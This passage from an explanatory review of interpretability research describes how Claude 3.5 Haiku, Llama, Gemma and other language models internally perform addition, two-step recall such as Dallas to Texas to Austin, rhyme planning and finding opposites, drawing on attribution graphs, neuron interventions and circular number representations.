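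The changes in Haiku's answer are better evidence than this agreement, some of which the intervention method guarantees. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, whereas adding the 6 to itself would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the particular digits. Negative feature activity also never occurs in normal use, so there may be no simple rule for what replaces the missing digit.

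The experiment gives stronger support for the division into two paths. Suppressing the _6 + _9 feature spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. This is roughly what we would expect from a size estimate without a last digit, and the range is narrow enough to contain at most one number ending in 5. If Haiku had 10,000 stored answers, damaging its information about one last digit should not reliably leave the tens digit unchanged. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the predictions more widely.

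### From one sum to all 10,000

A graph of 36 + 59 can't show whether Haiku adds 27 and 48 in the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues looked at connections between features that don't depend on the prompt. When one feature writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it at the same position, the strength of their connection is fixed by the transcoder's weights:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

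The sum runs over the layers between source $s$ and target $t$. The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the source writes in the direction the target reads.

These weights are usually hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. To avoid this problem, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They published a map of 2,931 features that are prominent in addition in the 18-layer model.

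Most of the remaining connections make sense. "Add" features feed lookup table features, which feed the matching sum features. Many features also directly make plausible answers more likely. The _6 + _9 feature does this for every number ending in 5, and a rough-estimate feature does it for every number in its range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that together favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues confirm this but call it a "graph of heuristics", because the early rules feed the later ones.

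This makes it less likely that 36 + 59 is a special case. But the weights leave out connections through attention, and they belong to the transcoder, not to Haiku itself. Some features don't fit the scheme. One promotes "simple" numbers (small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360). Others respond to sums that begin with particular digits. The researchers suspect that some of the less important features, which have roughly periodic patterns, may be by-products of how the model encodes numbers.

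### The same features where nobody has written a sum

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the _6 + _9 feature was active, and many were not arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45. In a business table, a cost column rose by about $9,000 a row, and the feature was active around the step from $26,880 to $35,820, which in thousands is 26 plus roughly 9.

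The third case was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, where the year comes next. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for "1995" contained five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums. It also contained two groups of features related to the journal's founding year, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

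In this case, suppressing the _6 + _9 feature had little direct effect on the prediction, but it weakened the later sum features enough to change the year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for _9 + _9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is more convincing than the earlier change from 95 to 98, because the researchers inserted a specific feature and the last digit became 8, as that feature's label predicts. The result would be hard to explain if the _6 + _9 feature merely happened to be active near numbers that end in 5.

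The evidence for the other two cases is weaker, since it shows only that the feature was active. The journal case uses 36 and 59 again, so it is clearer evidence that Haiku reuses the feature in a new context than that it reuses it with new numbers. We also can't tell from the examples how often the feature is active for unrelated reasons, because the researchers searched only among texts that activate it. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "often" a sum behind its activity, but they don't give a rate.

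The graphs also don't show how Haiku recognises that it should add. The citation contains no instruction to add, and the number 1959 doesn't appear in it. Haiku has to identify the journal, recall when it began and combine that with the volume number before the addition features can contribute. Which numbers it combines probably depends on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

Goodfire has since found similar reuse in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has an addition module in one layer that it also uses for questions about days and months. So this reuse isn't limited to Haiku or to cross-layer transcoders.

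### Checks in Llama

Arora and colleagues repeated part of the addition study with the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again using all 10,000 sums. They measured how well each neuron's contribution to the answer separated sums with a given last digit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect. For each digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, and its plot had the same thin diagonals as Haiku's features.

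As a control, they ran the same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which shouldn't matter in base-10 addition, and no neuron stood out. They found one neuron that separates odd from even sums and another for sums divisible by 5, which is reasonable because both properties depend only on the last digit. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and the researchers suggest that these may estimate the size of the sum instead. These results fit the two paths in Haiku well. However, the researchers searched for properties of the sum, not pairs of last digits, so the study doesn't test the lookup step.

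Automatic labels mostly didn't describe the neurons' roles in addition. For example, the label for one neuron for sums ending in 7 described years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents.

The transcoder might still have produced some of the structure in the Haiku graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had identified 28 neurons in one layer of that model that matter for the task. In three open-source transcoders, most of the features that wrote to the relevant part of that layer's output were close copies of those neurons. Only these copies strongly affected the answer, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features that matched no neuron were less reliable in general, and many did not reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from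 a different random seed.

This supports the addition features found in Llama, but it's only indirect evidence about Haiku. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't compare its features with its neurons. The Anthropic papers also used cross-layer transcoders. In two small open models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that rely most on cross-layer connections tend to resemble neurons least. They call this result preliminary, but it adds to doubts about the sequence of steps in cross-layer graphs.

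### Larger numbers, multiplication and newer models

Both Anthropic papers trace additions whose answers fit in a single output token. The answer to 48,371 + 27,956 takes several tokens, and the model has to write the first digits before the last ones, even though a carry from the last digits can change the first. Combining a rough estimate with the last digit wouldn't be enough, because an estimate that is off by a few units when the answer is 95 could be off by thousands when the answer is this large. There appears to be no published attribution graph that explains how a model does such additions.

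*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of arithmetic graphs, used to detect errors. The researchers built a graph for each step that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote while solving multi-step arithmetic problems. They summarised each graph's shape with measures such as the number of active features and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The classifier scored 92.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, against 76.5 for the best alternative method. In some cases, the researchers also corrected a faulty step by changing a single feature. So graphs of many unselected steps contain information about whether the calculation is going wrong. But the classifier doesn't identify the procedure the model follows, and the patterns that signal errors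 in arithmetic differ from those in other kinds of reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues give one small example involving multiplication, in which Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a plain sum. Other features respond to the expression having a further step, and when they are active, the same 4 + 5 features also activate a path that uses 9 as an intermediate value. The researchers call this suggestive of a general strategy, in which the model reuses one addition circuit and what happens to the result depends on the context. The example is more informative about how the model reuses a sum than about how it multiplies, since it could easily have memorised 9 × 3.

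Other methods suggest that harder multiplication works differently. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used probes and interventions to study products of a two-digit and a one-digit number. The model's representation of the product started as a rough magnitude and became exact in later layers. The computation was more spread out than for addition, and the model had no single stable code for the result as its internal states changed. In a model specially trained to multiply longer numbers, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that attention stores products of digit pairs and retrieves them when needed. An ordinary attribution graph would therefore miss the most important part of this mechanism.

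Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. Attribution graphs also work on later models, and Anthropic used them in its February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Outside researchers can build them for small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b with tools that Anthropic helped release. But the Haiku study appears to be the only detailed attribution-graph account of how a Claude model adds, and nobody has shown that newer Claude models use the same two paths.

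## Attribution graphs of unspoken steps and of opposites

When Haiku calculates (4 + 5) * 3, the 9 is an intermediate step that it doesn't write out. The best-known graph of such a step involves geography. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

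### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" without going through the Texas features. Haiku therefore seems to reason in two steps and use a direct association at the same time.

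The researchers tested the diagram by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. So Haiku represents the place and the kind of answer separately.

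The researchers then replaced Texas with California. They found features for California by asking the same question about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the Texas features were only a by-product of reading "Dallas". Similar swaps worked for some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to inject those features more strongly.

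The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much they contributed to the original answer or how often Haiku would be right without them. Pushing the Texas features below zero and adding the California ones could override the shortcut even if the shortcut normally contributes a lot.

### The same question in open models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap in the open model Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, while "Sacramento" ended at 30%. The remaining 9% could come from a shortcut, or from information about Texas that the chosen features didn't capture.

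Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended this to all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. They redirected Gemma's answer to the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% using random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% using features chosen only for their high influence in the graph. Attention was free to change during these tests, so the method didn't guarantee any of these successes. But 72.8% is an overestimate for the state step alone, because the researchers tried every combination of city, state and capital features for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. They made the same number of attempts with random features, so the labels clearly matter. But features for the target capital can promote the answer directly, without any intermediate step, so not every success depends on the state.

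Arora and colleagues reproduced the result in 2026 using the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of learned features. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 influential neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions and selected 23 neurons, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The Texas group contained only two neurons, and suppressing them made Llama answer with the capitals of other states. These interventions are stronger evidence than the matching labels, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for.

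They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 such questions. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". Llama then answered with the intermediate step, as we would expect if it had worked out the state but not yet converted it into a capital. This study used the model's own neurons, so a transcoder can't have created the Texas step.

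### Planning the end of a line

The Texas step influences the next word, but Lindsey and colleagues also found silent steps that influence a word much later. They asked Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", two candidates for the final word. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

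The researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The candidates also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make it easier to end the line with an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit". When they had it rewrite the whole line, it changed the sentence structure to fit the new ending.

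They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The 70% measures how reliably researchers can impose an ending, and is weak evidence of how often Haiku plans one by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed them, or Haiku may have improvised.

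### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers shouldn't infer a plan just because they can read a future word from a model's activity. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan. They require an internal representation of the future word or concept that meets two conditions:

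- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word later on, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and this later causes it to write "Austin". This meets the first condition but not the second, because the model can predict the intervening "is" without knowing which city comes next.

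Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". Choosing "an" requires it to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14B model did so on more than 80% of the prompts where "an" was correct.

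In the 14B model's graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying those features' activations by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed, including in the 4B and 8B models. These two models had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so the mechanism seems to be present but unreliable. The interventions hardly affected prompts that needed "a", which suggests "a" is the default.

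In a similar task involving arithmetic, the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. Models smaller than 14B could often work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Computing a value silently is therefore easier for these models than using it to choose the words that come before it.

Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but its graphs usually show it looking up the rhyme late. Towards the end of the second line, features that signal the line is about to end direct attention back to the first line, and the model copies the rhyming sound from there. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then often switched to the new rhyme, with about 40% accuracy, which meets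 the forward condition.

To test the backward condition, they took lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written under steering led up to it no better than the others. Even the 14B model showed no strong backward planning in couplets. In separate tests on prose, features for particular words sometimes led to whole phrases such as "in the night". This happened more often in larger models but was rare.

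Other studies also suggest that planning at the line break depends on the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 1B model, probes at the line break were 11 percentage points more accurate than probes at the first word of the next line, and in the 27B model the difference was 38 points. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that a feature for words rhyming with "night" in Gemma 2 9B is also active at the line break where the model could plan such a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no such pattern.

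Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one setup, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin also copied the model's entire activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took on the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying. The second test doesn't depend on finding the right features, so it is better evidence that this model chooses its rhyme late. This doesn't contradict the Haiku result, because Haiku is a different and probably much larger model, and in Haiku the injected word appeared at the end of the line.

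Planning may also occur outside poetry. Patel and colleagues used a language model to search 1,000 automatically labelled graphs for unusual behaviour. In one graph, Gemma-2-2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This could be backward planning, in which the model picks "Fork" to lead up to the river's name, but nobody has reported an intervention on this example.

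### Silent steps and reportable states

The state swaps show that models take silent intermediate steps, but not that they have an internal monologue in the sense of a series of reportable states. The researchers found Texas by tracing backwards from "Austin". They didn't test whether Haiku could report that it had used Texas, or whether it could hold the concept in mind during another task. Asking Haiku to name the state would prove little, since it could work out the answer again from the question. Haiku also wrongly said that it carried the 1 in 36 + 59, which shows that a model can use a calculation without being able to describe it correctly.

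The rhyme is closer to inner speech because "rabbit" influences several of the words Haiku writes before it. But "rabbit" and "habit" are active together as alternatives, so they don't form a sequence of thoughts. Later experiments on the J-space, the part of a model's activity associated with unspoken words, directly tested whether a model can report and hold concepts.

### Opposites in three languages

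Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs share most of their central features. Of the 27 features that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 are active in all three prompts, although only 10 are influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The shared features for "large" still often promote the English word more strongly than the French or Chinese one.

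The circuit has separate parts for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. The researchers replaced each part in turn.

| Part | Location of the features | Replacement | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Finding a synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, on "small" | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
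| Language | First few layers, last token | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that Haiku doesn't store a separate list of opposites for each language. But the synonym features only changed the answer at about four times their normal activity, so the intervention pushed Haiku well outside its usual range.

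Because it froze attention patterns, the original graph left out how "small" becomes "large". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and attends more to positions with higher scores. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking, $x_q$, and at the position it may read from, $x_k$. If we write both as sums of features, the score also becomes a sum:

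$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The approximation omits bias terms and whatever the features do not reconstruct.

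For the French prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a limited set of heads that carry the change from small to large. When they suppressed the "opposite" features that help direct these heads, the French word for "large" became less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". So "opposite" works at least partly by changing what the heads attend to.

Arora and colleagues looked for the same structure in Llama, using six words in nine languages. They found neurons for the language, the word and the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, but no single neuron for opposites in general. Llama may spread the computation of opposites over many neurons, or do much of it in attention, which their method freezes.

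### From "the opposite of small" to "not small"

Finding an opposite is easier than understanding "not" because common opposites come in fixed pairs. A model can learn that "small" goes with "large" and "hot" with "cold", and an attention head could move a concept to the other end of its scale. Something that is "not small" may be large or medium-sized. "An animal that is not an amphibian" has no scale to reverse. A dog, a trout and an eagle all qualify, so the model has to keep the category "animal" while excluding one part of it. It might suppress amphibians, or construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes other animals. Replacing "small" with "hot" can't distinguish these two mechanisms, because both words have a familiar opposite.

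No published attribution graph appears to show how a model processes the word "not". The closest is a study by Kamath and colleagues of how Haiku rejects false statements. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and then replaced "yellow" with "red". One set of attention heads responds when the colour fits the banana, and another responds when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The experiment didn't include any sentences with "not". To judge "A banana is not red", Haiku would have to check whether red fits the banana and then reverse the result.

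The same heads help Haiku check sums. It answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". Features for numbers that are five apart interact with the second number being added, and the heads respond to whether that number is 5. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku adds the numbers and compares the result with 23. Haiku can therefore check a sum by a different method from the one it uses to calculate 36 + 59.

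## How open models represent numbers and add them

Haiku's graphs show which features contribute to a sum, but not how the model stores the numbers those features respond to. Outside researchers can examine this in models with public weights, and they were studying arithmetic in such models before attribution graphs existed.

An early result, from 2023, was the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Goodfire later used to test attribution graphs. When the model predicts the year a war ended, attention heads carry the start year to the last position, and MLPs in later layers make years after it more likely. Any later year is acceptable, so a rough comparison is enough. Addition requires more precision because only one answer is right. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and three co-authors found that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for addition relied on Fourier features, which are parts of a number's representation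 that repeat at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and three other open models, using short prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. Llama 3 8B needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, to calculate correctly.

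Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of about thirty wrong ones. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron has only a small effect, but together they raise the logit of the right answer the most. Nikankin and colleagues see this "bag of heuristics" as neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

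An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers then switched off the neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on problems that didn't fit it. So the labels identify which problems a neuron helps with. But the researchers had defined the types themselves after looking at many neurons, and the results don't show whether the neurons are a loose collection of rules or parts of something more organised. For example, a neuron for "results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5" could be a separate rule or part of a larger method.

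### Numbers as positions on circles

Clocks represent time in a circular code. The hour hand returns to the same place every 12 hours, so it shows the time of day but not how many half-days have passed. Language models appear to store a number $n$ as positions on several such circles at once. On a circle with period $T$, the position is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

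which is an angle of $360° \times n/T$. Each circle occupies its own pair of directions in the residual stream. To add two numbers in this code, a model can add their angles on each circle separately. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example and works it out for periods 2, 5 and 10. The table gives the ideal angles for these periods and for two longer ones.

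| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, … |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14, 114, 214, … |

The positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 are enough to determine that the answer ends in 4, but not whether it is 4, 14 or 24, because adding 10 to a number brings it back to the same point on all three circles. The model needs a longer period or a separate estimate of size. The circle with period 20 rules out 4 and 24 but still allows 34, and the one with period 100 leaves 14 as the only possibility below 100.

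In theory, the period-100 circle would be enough by itself for small sums, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error would change the answer. On the period-2 circle, neighbours are on opposite sides. Goodfire suggests that models keep the short periods for this reason, though it considers the question open.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a straight line to the circles. Along the line, a number's position simply increases with its size. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase where each full turn also takes you up a floor. Their formula for the residual stream at a number $a$ is

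$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix $C$ determines where these nine quantities lie in the model's much larger vectors.

To test the formula, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activity for the right one. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, patching in the real activity raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Activity computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. Using the circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and using principal component analysis, a general-purpose way to summarize data, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order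 had no real effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

The 86% applies to the first number in an addition. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the model must store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by what they call the "Clock" algorithm, which rotates the helix for one number by the amount of the other. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert this into logits. Twenty of the model's 448 heads together have 84% of the effect of all 448. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to individual neurons as functions of the helices. With these modelled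 inputs, the most important 1% of neurons performed about 75% as well as with their real inputs.

They couldn't find the operation that adds the angles. A natural candidate is the identity

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. So there is good evidence for what goes into the MLPs and what comes out, and much less for how one becomes the other. The helix for $a + b$ also explained less of the activity in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds more accurately than GPT-J (98% against 80.5%). Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses a modified method because its neurons multiply two inputs together.

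### An addition module that also handles months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that models represent the months on a circle of their own, so Llama could have found the answer by moving six places around that circle, but it doesn't use this method.

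The researchers first searched for small sets of directions along which patching would change one part of the problem. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". This worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for patching the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could patch the answer instead. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition, which suggests that the model combines the inputs at the same place in all four tasks.

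They then patched activity from one task into the other. Activity from "6+8=" made Llama answer month questions with "February", and across the month questions such patches worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. Activity from "six months after August" made it answer a plain sum with 14. These transfers are better evidence than the original search, because the researchers had trained the search on each task separately and nothing in it required a month question to produce a number. For month questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a plain sum still produced the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. Llama must often add correctly and make its mistake afterwards, when it converts the total to a month.

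Sometimes the patched answer was exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The circular code explains this error. All the periods Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. They suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because the totals are always small.

To test the circles directly, the researchers located them using plain sums, then changed the model's position on them during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted towards the intended ones, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, so the circles at their normal size may not be enough to determine the answer.

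The module contains 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. With only these 28 left on in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%. The new errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers, so the set may lack some neurons with long periods. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group's combined output points to the right place on its circle. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as we would expect if the short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring numbers.

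For the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to one input on one side and the other input on the other, then multiply the two sides. The trigonometric identity needs such products. But in plain addition, both sides of every neuron respond to both numbers, so this doesn't settle how Llama adds the angles.

In a follow-up study, making the circles more regular improved Llama's accuracy, but the circles alone didn't account for the improvement. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used month questions with totals up to 96, of which Llama answered only 36.3% correctly. They trained a small add-on to move the model's representations of the month and the number of months closer to perfect circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% they got by training on the answers.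 But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles therefore also changed something else the model needed, which is plausible if many of the original errors came from converting the total to a month.

### Evidence for separate digits

Other researchers have found that models represent numbers by their digits, similar to how people write them. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained circular probes to recover the digits of numbers up to 2,000 in various bases. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. They succeeded for about 70% of numbers in base 5 and 16% or fewer in the other bases tested. Probes trained to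 recover the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so its use of digits is unsurprising. But Llama reads a number such as 375 as a single token, so it must have learned to separate the digits.

Their interventions had more modest results. For example, they gave Llama the prompt "375 + 0 =" and moved the tens digit halfway around its circle, which should change the answer to 325. Such changes produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar intervention on a straight-line code worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the answer, but the model may also store the number in another form.

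Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found groups of MLP neurons that control individual digits of the answer in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). For example, Llama 3 8B answers "347 + 231 =" with 578. Replacing the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773, should change the answer to 573. Such swaps produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These groups are far larger than Goodfire's module and together include about 60% of the neurons in an average layer. The swaps show that different neurons affect different digits, but they don't identify a compact circuit.

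The digits aren't stored completely separately either. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) edited individual digits of three-digit sums, such as changing 423 to 453. The direction that represents a given tens digit depends on the hundreds digit, so a direction learned from sums in the 400s didn't work for sums in the 700s. It mostly worked after Yan rotated it by an amount estimated from the data. Yan's edits are compatible with the swaps by Baeumel and colleagues if the model can vary each digit separately but represents it differently depending on the neighbouring digit.

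### Where the numbers meet

Several studies have found that Llama does the main calculation at the last token, in the second half of the model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little communication between tokens Llama 3 8B needs. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's activity with its average over other problems of the same form, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the last token read from earlier tokens in only two layers, and blocked it from doing so after that.

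For sums of three numbers, this restricted model solved 99.5% of the problems the full model could solve. So Llama can collect all three numbers at the last token and add them there, without first adding two of them at an earlier position. For sums of two numbers the figure was 85%, but it was close to zero for word problems and Python code, which require more communication between tokens to understand. It was also lower in two older models, at 62% in Pythia and 65% in GPT-J, so not all models divide the work into stages as sharply as Llama does.

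Yan found the same boundary for three-digit sums. Once the numbers had reached the last token, removing attention from all the remaining layers left accuracy essentially unchanged. Starting one layer earlier reduced accuracy to almost zero. The last layer that needs attention is layer 17 in Yan's numbering, which starts at 1, and layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 0. The answer takes several more layers to become readable, and it may take longer for harder problems. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the correct result appears around layers 35 to 38 for large subtractions and as early as layers 25 to 30 for small ones.

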